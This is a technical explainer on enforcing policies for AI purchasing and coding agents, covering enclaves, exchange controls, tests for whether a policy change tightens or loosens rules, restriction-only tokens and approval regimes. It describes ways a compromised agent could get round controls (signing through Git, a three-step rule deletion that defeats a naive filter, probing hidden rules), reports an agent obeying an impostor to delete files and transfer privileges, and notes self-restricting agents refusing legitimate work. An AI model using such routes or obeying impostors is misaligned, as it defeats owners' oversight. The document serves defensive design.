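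A second route to the same key causes the same problem. Sambrook and Sovio note that ordinary programming tools, such as Git, can use the hardware key directly, skipping every check in front of it. If an agent can run commands on such a machine, it can get a signature just by saving a code change in Git. Sambrook and Sovio recommend giving people and agents separate keys and keeping the direct connection off any machine the agent can reach.

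Keeping the check and the signing in one place does help prevent a kind of overspending that occurred in wallet contracts. AESP's worker checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the same remaining $190. It releases a reservation only if signing fails, because an agent that already has a signed transaction could submit it later. Wang has published working code with 208 software tests but has not yet reported how well AESP stops attacks. The target is to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or delaying at most 5% of legitimate ones.

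The agent and the enforcement point can also share a machine if the hardware isolates them from each other. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents at a lower hardware privilege level than the software enforcing their policies. A compromised agent therefore can't write to the enforcement software's memory, even though both run inside the same virtual machine.

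### Turnkey and Coinbase

Turnkey, a company that manages keys for other firms' software, uses secure enclaves, which are isolated environments whose code and memory the rest of the machine can't alter. According to Turnkey's *Secure enclaves*, the company generates keys, evaluates policies and produces signatures inside these enclaves. They have no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for anyone to log in. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code that an enclave is running.

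Turnkey's Agentic Payments product gives each agent a wallet but not the wallet's private key. The agent uses an API key to request signatures, and the enclave checks the recipient, contract, function, blockchain and amount before signing, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The customer can also require a person or another agent to approve large payments. An attacker who takes over the customer's server still can't get a signature on a payment that the policy forbids. Turnkey argues that competitors who check policies on ordinary servers lack this protection, because an attacker who takes over such a server can often alter the check.

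The enclaves have no permanent storage, so the policies have to be stored elsewhere. According to Turnkey's *Our approach*, an enclave must approve and cryptographically stamp each change to a customer's data before the policy engine will use it, so editing the database is not enough to change a policy. Any scheme of this kind also has to stop an attacker from supplying an old policy that still has a genuine stamp.

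The split depends as much on which credential the agent holds as on the hardware. *Turnkey policy engine for wallets*, a summary by the research firm Sacra, reports that a customer's "root quorum", a group of users with top-level authority, can override policies. An owner who lets the agent's credential count towards that quorum weakens the split, and removes it entirely if that credential is enough to meet the quorum on its own.

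Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, enforces its limits on its own servers. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that the company announced Agent Controls on 11 November 2026 for customers who let AI agents trade through their accounts. A customer can cap the size of each trade and the total over 24 hours. She can also set a percentage loss at which the agent stops trading until she turns it back on in the app. The Paypers reports that she changes these settings through her logged-in account, which requires a password and two-factor authentication, and that the agent can't change them. Coinbase has not yet released a planned control over what kinds of product an agent may trade.

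Coinbase customers don't handle any signing keys in this setup. Instead, the customer and the agent have separate ways to access the same account. Customers can conveniently ask the agent where to find the controls, but a compromised agent could send them to a fake login page. Coinbase also leaves customers with the risk of their agent's trades.

Coinbase has similar rules for a wallet that agents use to buy online services. Agents can't change the spending limits or send money to arbitrary addresses. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes the same pattern for companies. The agent holds no private keys, and Fireblocks applies the limits before signing.

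### Compared with a wallet contract

An owner who uses a wallet contract has to trust its code and the computers that jointly run the blockchain, while an owner who runs her own gateway has to trust everyone who can control the gateway machine. Turnkey tries to reduce how much its customers must trust its staff. It states that no single developer at the company can alter an enclave or reconstruct its core secrets, though several acting together might. The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) reports helping Turnkey improve how its enclaves verify one another.

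Turnkey's customers also depend on Amazon, because its hardware and hypervisor (the software that divides a machine into virtual ones) keep the enclaves isolated, according to AWS. This kind of isolation doesn't stop every attack. Bodea and colleagues, whose system uses comparable hardware from AMD and Nvidia, don't claim to stop physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing. A Coinbase customer has to trust Coinbase completely, but the exchange already holds her assets, so relying on it to enforce the agent's limits adds little risk.

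Anyone, including an attacker, can read the rules in a public blockchain contract, such as the cap and the approved suppliers. *aiAuthZ* hides its policy from the agent, but it gives a reason for each refusal, such as the forbidden file path, and doesn't count refused requests towards the rate limit, so a compromised agent could work out many of the rules by trial and error. According to Turnkey's *Introducing verifiable policy decisions*, developers can get cryptographic proof that a policy decision took place inside an enclave. The proof doesn't show that the code is free of bugs or that the policy is sensible. Coinbase's customers can see their settings but have to trust what the company says about how its servers apply them.

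If a service holds the only copy of a key, an outage stops both the agent and the owner from paying. The money may be safe, but a firm could miss a payment due that day. A backup key would solve this, though it needs as much protection as the owner key. A wallet contract keeps working as long as its blockchain does, so the owner can still reach the money if the agent's usual relay fails. If a gateway only returns verdicts, the agent's software has to treat a missing answer as a refusal. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the policy by overloading the gateway.

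Services can cover more kinds of action than contracts. *aiAuthZ* can refuse an email or a command, and Coinbase can halt trading after a whole portfolio loses a set percentage of its value. But a service controls an action only if the agent has no other way to perform it. Money in a wallet contract can leave only through the contract's code. A service has the same control when the action needs a key or password that only the service holds. For actions like searching the web or opening a file on the agent's own machine, the owner has to block the agent's other ways of doing them herself.

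An owner can also combine the two. The firm could keep its budget in a wallet contract and have an enclave hold the contract's session key. Each payment would have to pass the enclave's checks, and an attacker who broke into the enclave would still be limited by the contract's $500 cap. But the firm would have to keep two policies consistent, and a failure in either system would stop the agent's payments.

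## Which policy changes really are tightenings?

Some changes to an owner's policy could safely come from someone else. For example, if a fraud monitor could only shrink the set of permitted actions, a thief who took it over could stop the agent's purchases but could not enable new ones. Before an enforcement point accepts a change from such a monitor, it has to establish that the change is a tightening, which the wording of the change does not reliably show.

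As before, A(P) is the permitted set of policy P. A change from P to P′ is a tightening if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise a loosening. Removing supplier C from the approved list is a tightening. Replacing all three suppliers with supplier D is a loosening because the agent could not pay D before, even though it can now pay only one supplier.

The swap also shows that policies are only partly ordered, because two policies can each permit something the other refuses, and then neither is tighter. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls such policies incomparable and describes a move between them as a lateral reconfiguration. For security purposes, a lateral move has to count as a loosening. It does in *Progent*, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025) that controls which tools an agent may call. They formally define a change as an expansion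 unless the old permitted set contains all of the new one. But their informal description calls a change an expansion if the new set is strictly larger than the old, and a programmer who worked from that description alone could write a check that allows the swap to supplier D.

A simple enforcement point can compare policies field by field, checking that no cap is higher, no supplier is new and no end date is later. If every field passes, and the running totals and the periods they cover stay the same, the change is a tightening. The check sometimes rejects harmless changes, such as raising the limit on a single payment from $500 to $600 while the daily cap remains $500, which permits nothing new. The owner then has to provide an extra signature, but loses no money.

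### Three changes that only look tighter

Suppose someone replaces a limit of "$500 a day" with "$450 per 12 hours". The agent can now spend $900 a day, with $450 before noon and $450 after. But the new policy also refuses some payments the old one permitted, such as a single payment of $480, so neither policy is strictly tighter than the other.

A cap of $250 per 12 hours would be a tightening if the periods start at midnight and noon. If they start at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., each calendar day overlaps three of them, and the agent could spend $750 between one midnight and the next. It is safer to keep the daily cap and add the 12-hour cap, so a payment must satisfy both. If C is the set of actions the added rule permits, the new permitted set is A(P) ∩ C, which can't contain anything outside A(P).

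In the second case, the agent has already spent $400 of its $500 daily cap when someone cuts the cap to $300. The enforcement point saves this as a new policy with a new counter, which starts at zero. Before the change, the agent could spend another $100 that day. Now it can spend another $300, for a total of up to $700. If the enforcement point had kept the old count, the agent would have been over its new cap and unable to spend anything until midnight. Catching this fault requires comparing the remaining budget (the cap minus the amount spent) before and after the change. Comparing only the policies would miss it, because the new cap is lower.

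A party allowed to make only "tightenings" of this kind could abuse that permission by cutting the cap by $1 each time the budget ran out. After nine cuts, the agent could have spent $500 + $499 + … + $491, or $4,955, in a single day. In wallets that replace a policy instead of editing it, such as ERC-8196 and ERC-8199, the developer has to make sure that any daily total carries over to the new policy.

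The third case is a change that removes or replaces deny rules. The owner lets the agent pay every supplier in the firm's directory, then adds a deny rule for supplier C because of a dispute. In Claude Code and in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, a deny rule overrides any allow rule that covers the same request. If someone deletes the deny rule, the agent can pay C again. A check that looks only for new allow rules will miss this loosening, because the change only removed text. Replacing the list of deny rules is also a loosening, unless the new list covers everything the old one did.

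### Permissions that run out

Some policies give the agent a fixed number of uses of each permission, and narrowing one of these permissions can loosen the policy. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language with such permissions, describes a task in which the agent may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. For each request, the monitor uses the first permission that fits and still has a use left, so the agent can delete A and then B.

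Now suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A uses it up and leaves nothing that covers B, so the legitimate task fails, but the agent can now delete A twice. The reverse change, narrowing the first permission from "A or B" to "B", isn't really a tightening, because it lets the agent delete A and then B, which the monitor previously refused.

Shivakumar and colleagues therefore compare whole sequences of calls. They want to show that a revised policy still permits every sequence the old one did, so that no working task breaks. The same mathematics can be used to identify tightenings by swapping the two policies, to check that the old policy permits every sequence the new one does. Lowering a quota is a tightening if the order of the permissions and the record of past use stay the same. Removing permissions from the end of the list is also a tightening.

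The researchers who designed the checks tested them on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checks certified all 21 revisions that kept every task working and none of the 30 that broke a task. The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies. An enforcement point that handles several payments at once would need a separate argument.

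### Deny rules and the people who wrote them

A policy may contain rules from several parties. The owner might block supplier C permanently while the fraud monitor blocks supplier B for an hour. The monitor should be able to lift its own block, even though that loosens the policy. Fei and colleagues found that a party trusted only to answer a coding agent's permission prompts could also change the rules. They then worked out when an enforcement point can allow a loosening like the monitor's.

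The denied set M(R) of a policy R contains every action that some check refuses. Any other action is assumed to be possible, because the party answering the prompts can approve it. Under that assumption, a change from R to R′ is a tightening if everything refused under R is still refused under R′, that is, if M(R′) ⊇ M(R). The owner starts with a policy R₀, other parties send updates, and a filter accepts or rejects each one. The filter is safe if M(R) ⊇ M(R₀) for every policy R that any sequence of updates can produce.

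If nobody has recorded who wrote each rule, the filter is safe if and only if every update it accepts is a tightening. The "if" half holds because a sequence of updates can't shrink the denied set when no single update does.

For the other half, suppose the filter accepts an update that permits a payment to B, which the current policy refuses. That may be harmless if the fraud monitor wrote the rule against B, but the policy could be identical if the owner had written that rule herself. The filter has the same information in both cases, so it would accept the update even when the rule was the owner's, and she would lose her restriction. A safe filter therefore has to treat every rule as the owner's, so the monitor can't lift its own block.

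A filter that examines only the update, without reading the current rules, may accept an update only if it would be a tightening under every possible policy. It therefore has to reject every deletion of a deny rule, while a filter that reads the rules can accept a deletion if another deny rule covers the same requests.

This result holds for any policy language and any way of combining rules, but applying it requires considering every check that uses the policy. Suppose the firm's network filter lets the agent connect only to sites named in allow rules. While the owner's deny rule for C is in force, adding "allow C" doesn't change the payment check's decisions. But it does let the agent connect to C's site, so the update is a loosening.

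### What a record of authorship makes possible

If the enforcement point labels each rule with its author, it can let the monitor lift its own block. Let R_c be the rules that party c wrote. When party e sends an update u, the filter computes the new policy u(R) and checks that

M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than e.

The update may reduce what e's own rules deny, but it must not reduce what anyone else's rules deny. So the fraud monitor can remove its rule against B. If the owner has also blocked B, her rule stays and the agent still can't pay B.

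Fei and colleagues show that a party can get around a simpler filter that checks only whether anyone else's rules deny the newly permitted action at the time of the update. The party first adds its own copy of the owner's rule against C, which permits nothing new. It then deletes the owner's rule, which also permits nothing new because the copy is still there. Finally, it deletes the copy, which by then is the only rule against C. The simpler filter allows all three steps, even though together they remove the owner's restriction. The filter that checks each author's rules separately rejects the second step.

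The guarantee depends on which parties the labels distinguish. If two plugins share a label, any filter that lets each plugin lift its own restrictions also lets it lift the other's. A label that marks only the owner's rules would protect those rules, but one plugin could still remove another plugin's restrictions. The labels must also be ones that the parties they describe cannot change.

Labels do not help with a check like the network filter above, which permits exactly what its allow rules list. If anyone adds a site, the agent can reach it immediately, even if another party would have objected. The enforcement point has to reject such additions or read the list from a place other parties can't write to.

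A designer can avoid comparing rules by letting each party delete or replace only the rules that carry its own label. This restriction rejects some harmless edits to other parties' rules. In Fei and colleagues' simulation, checking labels was about a hundred times faster than comparing rules, although every filter they tested took at most 1.2 milliseconds.

Some systems rank their rules and apply the highest-ranked match, rather than letting deny rules always override. In these systems a new allow rule can override an old deny rule, which matters when someone answers "always allow" and the system saves the answer as a rule, often a broader one than the request. Fei and colleagues prove that saving such answers is safe only if each saved rule covers exactly the approved request or ranks no higher than any of the owner's deny rules. In their simulations of systems where the latest matching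 rule applies, saving a rule that covered every command with the same first word lost one of the owner's restrictions in 2,567 of 5,000 runs, while saving only the exact command lost none.

### When the patterns themselves are hard to compare

A filter that accepts harmless deletions must check whether the remaining deny rules still block everything the deleted rule blocked. This is trivial with a plain list of suppliers but harder when rules contain wildcards, which are symbols that stand for other text.

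If a policy uses only one kind of wildcard, a fast method can check exactly whether deleting a rule loosens it. Suppose the firm denies payments to accounts matching "C-*", where the asterisk stands for any text, and also has a narrower rule, "C-uk-*". To check whether the narrower rule can be deleted, the filter replaces its asterisk with a character that no rule uses, giving, say, "C-uk-#", and looks for a match among the remaining rules. "C-*" matches, so the deletion doesn't loosen the policy. Deleting "C-*" instead would loosen it, because no remaining rule matches "C-#".

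Fei and colleagues prove that the question becomes coNP-hard with two or more kinds of wildcard, so no known method is fast in every case. It is hard because several rules can together cover a pattern that none of them covers alone. If a question mark stands for exactly one character, "C" and "C?*" together cover everything that "C*" does, because the text after the C is either empty or at least one character long. A pattern with 20 asterisks has more than a million combinations, since each asterisk can match either empty or non-empty text. The proof uses these combinations to represent the true and false values in a logical formula, so that a deletion is harmless exactly when the formula is always true.

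Claude Code's rules for file paths use three kinds of wildcard. A filter can handle these by accepting a deletion only when a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. This test is quick and never accepts a harmful deletion, though it rejects some harmless ones. For an agent's spending policy, it seems easier to leave out wildcards and list suppliers by name.

### Repairing a deployed agent

Fei and colleagues used these results to design a fix for Claude Code, which does not record who wrote each rule. They put one validator at the step where the software applies and saves all the updates that arrive with answers to its prompts. The validator rejects updates that delete or replace deny rules, as well as new allow rules that would widen the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. If it rejects an update, it rejects the whole answer, including the approval,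 because nobody gave the approval without the update.

In tests on modified copies of the software, the owner's rules and the sandbox held in all 42 runs, and ordinary "always allow" rules still worked. The researchers also tested seven filters on 20,000 random sequences of updates in a model of the software's settings. The four filters that they classify as safe, based on their theorems, never lost one of the owner's restrictions. A filter that protected only the deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the sequences, and the software's existing behaviour lost some restriction in more than half.

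A small implementation mistake broke even the safe filters. When they searched for a covering rule across all the settings at once, they could accept a deny rule that lasted one session as a replacement for a deleted permanent one. The restriction later disappeared in 238 runs with one filter and 51 with another. For a purchasing agent, a one-hour block on C therefore can't justify deleting the permanent one.

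The repair would inconvenience few people. Of 2,227 plugins the researchers fetched from the vendor's marketplace, only two send policy updates, and both would keep working. All the tests ran on Linux. The validator covers only updates that come with answers, so other files that affect later decisions, such as the agent's instruction files, need their own protection. Until a vendor adopts such a check, owners can keep their deny rules in administrator-only settings, which no answer can change.

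The theory also seems to apply beyond one product. Fei and colleagues examined 13 permission designs in ten agent systems and predicted whether each would keep the owner's restrictions. They based each prediction only on what other parties could change, how the system combined rules and whether it recorded who wrote them. All 13 predictions were right, including five written down before they ran the software.

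### Comparing policies automatically

To check whether a change is a tightening, comparison tools translate each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits. A program called an SMT solver then searches for a request that makes the new formula true and the old one false. If it proves that no such request exists, the change is a tightening. If it finds one, the owner can see an example of what the change would newly permit. Testing sample requests can't prove that a change is a tightening, because the samples may miss a newly permitted request.

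Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers such a comparison for the policies that control access to its customers' accounts. Its CheckNoNewAccess check compares an existing policy with a new one and returns PASS or FAIL. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that the check returns FAIL in the rare cases where the analysis can't decide, which is the side a careful owner would want it to err on. AWS also shows developers how to run the check every time someone proposes a change to a policy file.

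An enforcement point needs only a PASS or FAIL, but a person editing a policy may want to know more. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that classifies a new set of Cedar policies as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In its example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three shorter ones. The original rule lets people view their own photos and other people's public ones. The new version has a separate rule forbidding access to private files, which accidentally stops people from viewing their own private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive. Cedar's command-line tool can similarly check whether one set of policies implies another. If the new set implies the old one, the change is a tightening.

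An error could make the comparison tool certify a loosening as safe, so the tool needs checking too. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS proves its Cedar analyses correct with Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Work on the proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation from policies to formulas during development. On eight example applications, the tool took less than 20 milliseconds to write each query and less than 40 to solve it, and it found possible mistakes in three of the applications. At that speed, an enforcement point could check every proposed change before accepting it.

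Shi and colleagues use a solver this way while an agent is running. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, the agent reads a to-do list and finds that it must post a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion, so it needs approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model proposes allowing messages only to alice. The solver confirms that this is a narrowing, and the system applies it without approval. If planted text causes the model to propose a tool for sending email to a stranger, the solver classifies that as an expansion.

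On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of the policy changes needed approval. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policies, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, had already reduced it to 2.5%. The simulated user in that test approved every expansion, so the result is evidence that the model wrote good policies, but it doesn't show how much the solver's check adds.

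These tools compare the text of policies, but the permitted set also depends on facts stored elsewhere. For example, AWS says its check can't determine whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. If a purchasing policy allows payments to "approved suppliers" and the firm keeps that list in a separate directory, adding D to the directory is a loosening that comparing policies won't detect.

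Running totals cause the same problem. Suppose the enforcement point supplies the amount spent so far and the policy compares it with the cap. A solver would correctly report that a cap of $300 is tighter than one of $500, but it would not account for the counter being about to restart. It would correctly reject the change to $450 per 12 hours, because the two policies refer to different totals and it could find a case in which the day's budget is used up and the half-day's is not. But it would reject $250 per 12 hours for the same reason, even with periods starting at midnight and noon, unless someone specified how the two totals are related. An owner who relies on automated comparison therefore needs separate rules to protect the counters and any lists the policy refers to.

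### Tokens that can only lose powers

A designer can avoid having to judge whether each change is a tightening by choosing a format that can't express a loosening. Such a format is useful when an agent passes part of its work to another agent. OAuth, the most widely used system for giving software limited access to an account, doesn't offer one. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, explains that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow what the token permits.

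Birgisson and colleagues introduced an alternative called macaroons in 2014. Suppose a payment service gives the purchasing agent a token for payments of up to $500 to A, B or C. The service uses a secret key k to compute a tag, t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier), from the token's identifier. HMAC is a standard function that computes a tag from a key and a message, and nobody can work backwards from the tag to the key.

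To let a sub-agent pay only B, the agent adds the restriction "recipient is B" to the token and computes a new tag, t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "recipient is B"), using the old tag as the key. It gives the sub-agent the token with t₁ but without t₀. The sub-agent could add a further restriction, such as a limit of $120, in the same way. When someone presents the token, the service starts from k, recomputes every tag in order and compares the last one with the tag on the token. Then it applies all the restrictions. To remove "recipient is B", the sub-agent would need t₀, which it never received and can't calculate from t₁.

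*CAPMAS* (2026) uses this method for groups of agents. In its example, a manager agent restricts a token to read-only access before passing it to an agent that queries a database. *AIP* also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed delegation tokens based on macaroons.

Anyone who checks a macaroon by recomputing its tags needs the secret key, which they could also use to forge tokens. *AIP* therefore describes macaroons as suitable where every verifier is trusted. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes each Biscuit token as carrying a series of signed blocks that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer.

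Several designs apply the same principle to agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states it as K_{i+1} ⊆ K_i, where K_i is the set of powers at step i of a chain of delegations. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the token it passes on, and the system treats a token as malformed if it would widen the previous one. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking each token's signature, comparing its restrictions with those of the token before it in the chain, and making sure that nobody has cancelled it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) keeps the permissions in a central table instead. Its monitor creates a new permission only if it is narrower than one that is still active, and cancelling a permission also cancels all those derived from it.

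The first token in a chain has no earlier one to limit it, so an attacker who controls the issuer can grant himself whatever the issuer can grant. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a rival to *AIP*, the agent's developer signs an outer limit and the owner grants a subset of it. An attacker who takes over the owner's system still can't exceed the developer's limit. This may not help much for a purchasing agent, because a developer who sells to many firms has to set a limit loose enough for all of them.

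Few owners can buy any of this ready-made. Okta, which sells identity software, says that no major identity provider supports macaroons or Biscuit natively, although companies can imitate some of their features with OAuth.

Even with restriction-only tokens, the enforcement point has to count all the sub-agents' payments against one budget, because otherwise each sub-agent could spend the full cap. A restriction limits only the agent that receives the narrower token. The purchasing agent still has the original, so an attacker who takes over that agent can ignore every restriction it added for others. To reduce what the purchasing agent itself can do, someone has to change the policy at the enforcement point or cancel the original token.

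## Who may tighten the rules, and what should loosening require?

An enforcement point that can recognise a tightening can require less approval for it than for a loosening, because a mistaken tightening usually does less harm. If a fraud monitor blocks supplier B by mistake, the firm gets its printer paper a day late, but the firm may never recover money sent to recipient X, whom someone added by mistake. A single trusted party can tighten the policy at once. A loosening needs the owner's signature, and a large one may also need a second signer or a waiting period.

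Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, prove what this rule achieves for agents that keep learning after deployment. In their design, a change counts as a tightening only if the new limits lie within the old ones and the code that works out what each action does is at least as strict as before. Without the second condition, someone could lower the cap and, in the same update, install code that overlooks the second payment in a batch. Every other change needs the owner's signature. The probability that the agent ever widens its own permissions is then at most

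ε_signature + ε_digest + ε_bypass.

These are the probabilities that an attacker forges a signature, finds two policies with the same digest, or gets past the check through a software flaw. Standard cryptography makes the first two negligible. The theorem gives no value for the third, but the flaws that auditors found in wallet contracts suggest that software flaws account for most of the risk.

### A procedure for accepting changes

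When a message proposes a policy change, the enforcement point can handle it as follows.

1. Verify the signature, serial number and timestamp, and check that the sender may propose this kind of change.
2. Compare the proposed policy with the one in force, carrying over the running totals.
3. If the change is a tightening, apply it immediately, log it and tell the owner.
4. If it is a loosening, hold it until the owner signs. If it is a large one, also wait for a second signer or for a delay to pass.
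5. If it is mixed, meaning that it permits something new and also refuses something old, treat all of it as a loosening unless the sender has asked to split it.
6. Before applying a change that has been waiting, check that the policy it was meant to replace is still in force.

The first step applies to restrictions as well. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. Orders that appear only to restrict an agent can therefore also destroy data and give power to someone else.

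Qin and colleagues treat every mixed change as a loosening. Splitting one can be useful when the restriction is urgent. Suppose criminals have taken over supplier C's bank account and the fraud monitor proposes replacing C with D. The enforcement point can remove C now and leave D for the owner to approve. In general, it first permits only A(P) ∩ A(P′), the actions allowed under both the old policy P and the new policy P′, and adopts P′ once the owner has signed. It should split a change only when the sender asks, because splitting a proposal to replace all three suppliers with D would leave the agent unable to pay anybody until the owner signs.

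The sixth step handles a policy change that takes effect while another is pending. In Qin and colleagues' design, the owner signs the digest of the current policy together with the old policy, the new one, a reason, the time and a one-time number. Suppose she signs an increase from $500 to $600, but the fraud monitor cuts the cap to $100 before the increase takes effect. The enforcement point refuses her change because it refers to a policy no longer in force, and she can decide again knowing about the alarm. A compromised monitor could block every change she signs by cutting the cap by $1 each time, so her order to dismiss the monitor should work whatever policy is in force.

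### How much to ask for a loosening

Wang sorts changes that loosen the rules into two grades, and the owner's key must sign both. The owner has to confirm with her face or fingerprint if a change raises any maximum, widens the agent's scope or clears the list of permitted addresses, presumably because an empty list would let the agent pay anyone. She only has to confirm on a review screen for other loosening changes, such as adding an address, removing a time restriction, lowering the minimum balance, extending the end date or switching off the review of first payments.

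This grading seems wrong for a purchasing agent. Raising the cap to $600 lets a compromised agent buy more toner from known suppliers, while adding X to the list lets an attacker take $500 a day in cash. Adding a recipient should require at least as strong a check as raising the cap.

Shi and colleagues let the user approve every expansion automatically, refuse every one, review each one or set different rules for different tools. They suggest automatic approval for tools that only read trusted local data. Automatic approval in effect lets the agent do everything the tool can do, since no expansion is refused. That may be fine for a price catalogue, but it would make the limits on a payment tool meaningless.

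### Two signatures in AAM/5C

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) presents AAM/5C, a reference design for large organisations whose computer systems are partly run by agents. The design has one regime for changes that loosen the rules and another for changes that tighten them.

Permissive changes include adding a class of actions and raising a ceiling. A Policy Engineer drafts the change, and two other people must sign it: the Intent Architect, who sets the business objectives and the limits of autonomy, and the Policy Auditor, who checks the policies. The system then publishes the result under a new policy epoch. Nobody may both draft and audit policies for the same area. The agents can't write to the policy store, so an attacker trying to loosen a policy through this process must compromise two people.

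Either the Intent Architect or the Policy Auditor can make a restrictive change alone, such as lowering a ceiling. The change applies immediately, and the others hear about it afterwards. The person acting can use only controls that the signed policy already provides and can't write new rules, which largely avoids having to judge whether a new rule is really a tightening. The Policy Engineer later writes the change up as an ordinary policy for both the Architect and the Auditor to sign.

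Goujon also requires a minimum interval between permissive changes, to stop the system from switching back and forth between incompatible rules. For finance, he suggests a starting range of 30 seconds to 5 minutes. That might keep the software stable, but it is too short for a person to notice a bad change and object.

Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, justifies the fast route by saying that "a default refusal creates no new security risk". That is reasonable for payments, but some actions protect the firm. If the purchasing agent also cancels fraudulent orders, a restriction that removes its right to cancel leaves those orders in place. An owner should identify such actions in advance and exempt them from the fast route. AAM/5C is also still only a design. Goujon reports no measurements, and his book has not been peer reviewed.

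### Delays in Morpho's lending vaults

Morpho's software already applies a similar rule to real money. Depositors put cryptocurrency into a vault, a contract that lends it through approved markets and caps how much can go to each market or type of collateral. *Roles & Capabilities* describes four roles that share control of Morpho's current vaults.

| Role | Can do immediately | Can do only after a delay, if one is set |
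|---|---|---|
| Owner | Appoint or replace the Curator and Sentinels, transfer ownership | – |
| Curator | Lower caps | Raise caps, approve new places to lend, add or remove Allocators, change the delays |
| Sentinel | Lower caps, cancel waiting changes, pull money back into the vault | – |
| Allocator | Move money between approved places, within the caps | – |

The Allocator most resembles a purchasing agent. It is often a bot with its key on a connected machine, and it can't change its own caps. To raise a cap, the Curator submits the change and waits. A Sentinel can cancel the change during the wait, and afterward anyone can trigger it.

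Each vault has its own delay settings. Morpho's app shows a three-day delay on one live vault for raising a cap or approving a new place to lend. Morpho says the delay gives depositors time to leave if they disagree with a change. A firm with a purchasing agent has no depositors, so a delay helps it only if someone watches for pending changes and can cancel them.

A Curator who wants to shorten the delay on a function must also wait out that function's current delay. Otherwise, a thief with the Curator's key could cut the delay to zero and raise a cap a moment later. A thief with the Owner's key could make himself Curator and dismiss the Sentinels immediately, but he would still have to wait three days to raise a cap on the vault above, and depositors could withdraw in the meantime.

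None of this works until someone sets the delays. According to Morpho's *Manage Vault V2 Roles*, they start at zero, so a Curator can submit a change and carry it out right away. Zero delays are convenient while setting up a vault but dangerous if nobody raises them afterwards.

Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* tells Sentinels to cancel any pending increase for a market before cutting its cap to zero. Otherwise, anyone could trigger an increase whose waiting period had ended and raise the cap again right after the cut. The same could happen to the purchasing agent's owner if a loosening she had already approved were still pending when the fraud monitor cut the cap.

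Morpho delays removing an Allocator, just as it delays adding one, which would suit a payment agent badly. If a thief steals an Allocator bot's key, the Curator may be unable to remove the bot for days, and a Sentinel has to contain it by cutting the caps. Cancelling an agent's session key should take effect immediately.

### Restrictions that nobody can lift

In both AAM/5C and Morpho, people with enough authority can usually undo a restriction eventually. Some other systems offer restrictions that even the owner can't lift before they expire.

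Landlock, a security feature of Linux, lets a running program give up access to files and network ports. The program can add more restrictions but can't remove any. The restrictions last until the process ends, and any programs it starts inherit them. Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 storage service, has a compliance mode that prevents everyone, including the account's root user, from deleting or overwriting a stored version of a file before a set date. The customer can postpone that date but can't bring it forward.

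Such a restriction holds even against a thief who has the owner key. An owner could, for example, fix the purchasing agent's cap at $500 until the end of the quarter. But she then couldn't raise it if the firm suddenly needed $900 of replacement parts in one day, or if a typing error had set it at $50.

On Morpho, a Curator can "abdicate" a function, so that no Curator can ever use it again. If the Curator gave up the function for raising caps, depositors would know that the caps could only fall. But if a Sentinel later cut them to zero, the vault's lending would stop for good. Abdicating is also subject to a delay, which is seven days on the vault described above, more than twice the wait for raising a cap. The longer delay makes sense because giving up a power permanently can do lasting harm, even though it permits nothing new.

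### Should the agent be able to tighten its own rules?

The agent is often the first to see something suspicious. Before opening an unfamiliar supplier's website, it could give up its right to make payments for the rest of the session. If the site contained planted instructions, the agent might follow them, but the enforcement point would refuse any payment. The agent has to give up the right before it opens the site, because it is unlikely to restrict itself once it has accepted an attacker's instructions.

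Qin and colleagues let the agent tighten the rules without a signature. They also tested a softer kind of self-restraint, in which an agent reads a record of its refused requests and writes itself a general rule about what to avoid. This rule affects only what the agent requests, and the enforcement point doesn't use it, so a bad rule can make the agent request too little but can't give it more power. With three small open models, the share of forbidden requests on new tasks fell from 34% to 0%, from 43% to 26% and from 55% to 43% when the agents used their rules. Each model had only seven new tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant.

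A control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers scrambled which reason went with which refusal, the resulting rules worked as well as the originals for one model and better for the other two. The models seem to have learned to avoid broad kinds of action, which suggests that an agent that restricts itself may also refuse a lot of legitimate work. Larger models might write more precise rules, but the study didn't test any.

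Letting the agent make restrictions that the enforcement point applies is riskier, because a compromised agent can use them to stop the system from doing its job (a denial of service). It could remove every supplier or cut the cap to zero. It could also remove only A and B, which would mainly benefit C by sending it all the firm's orders. Each of these changes passes the test for a tightening.

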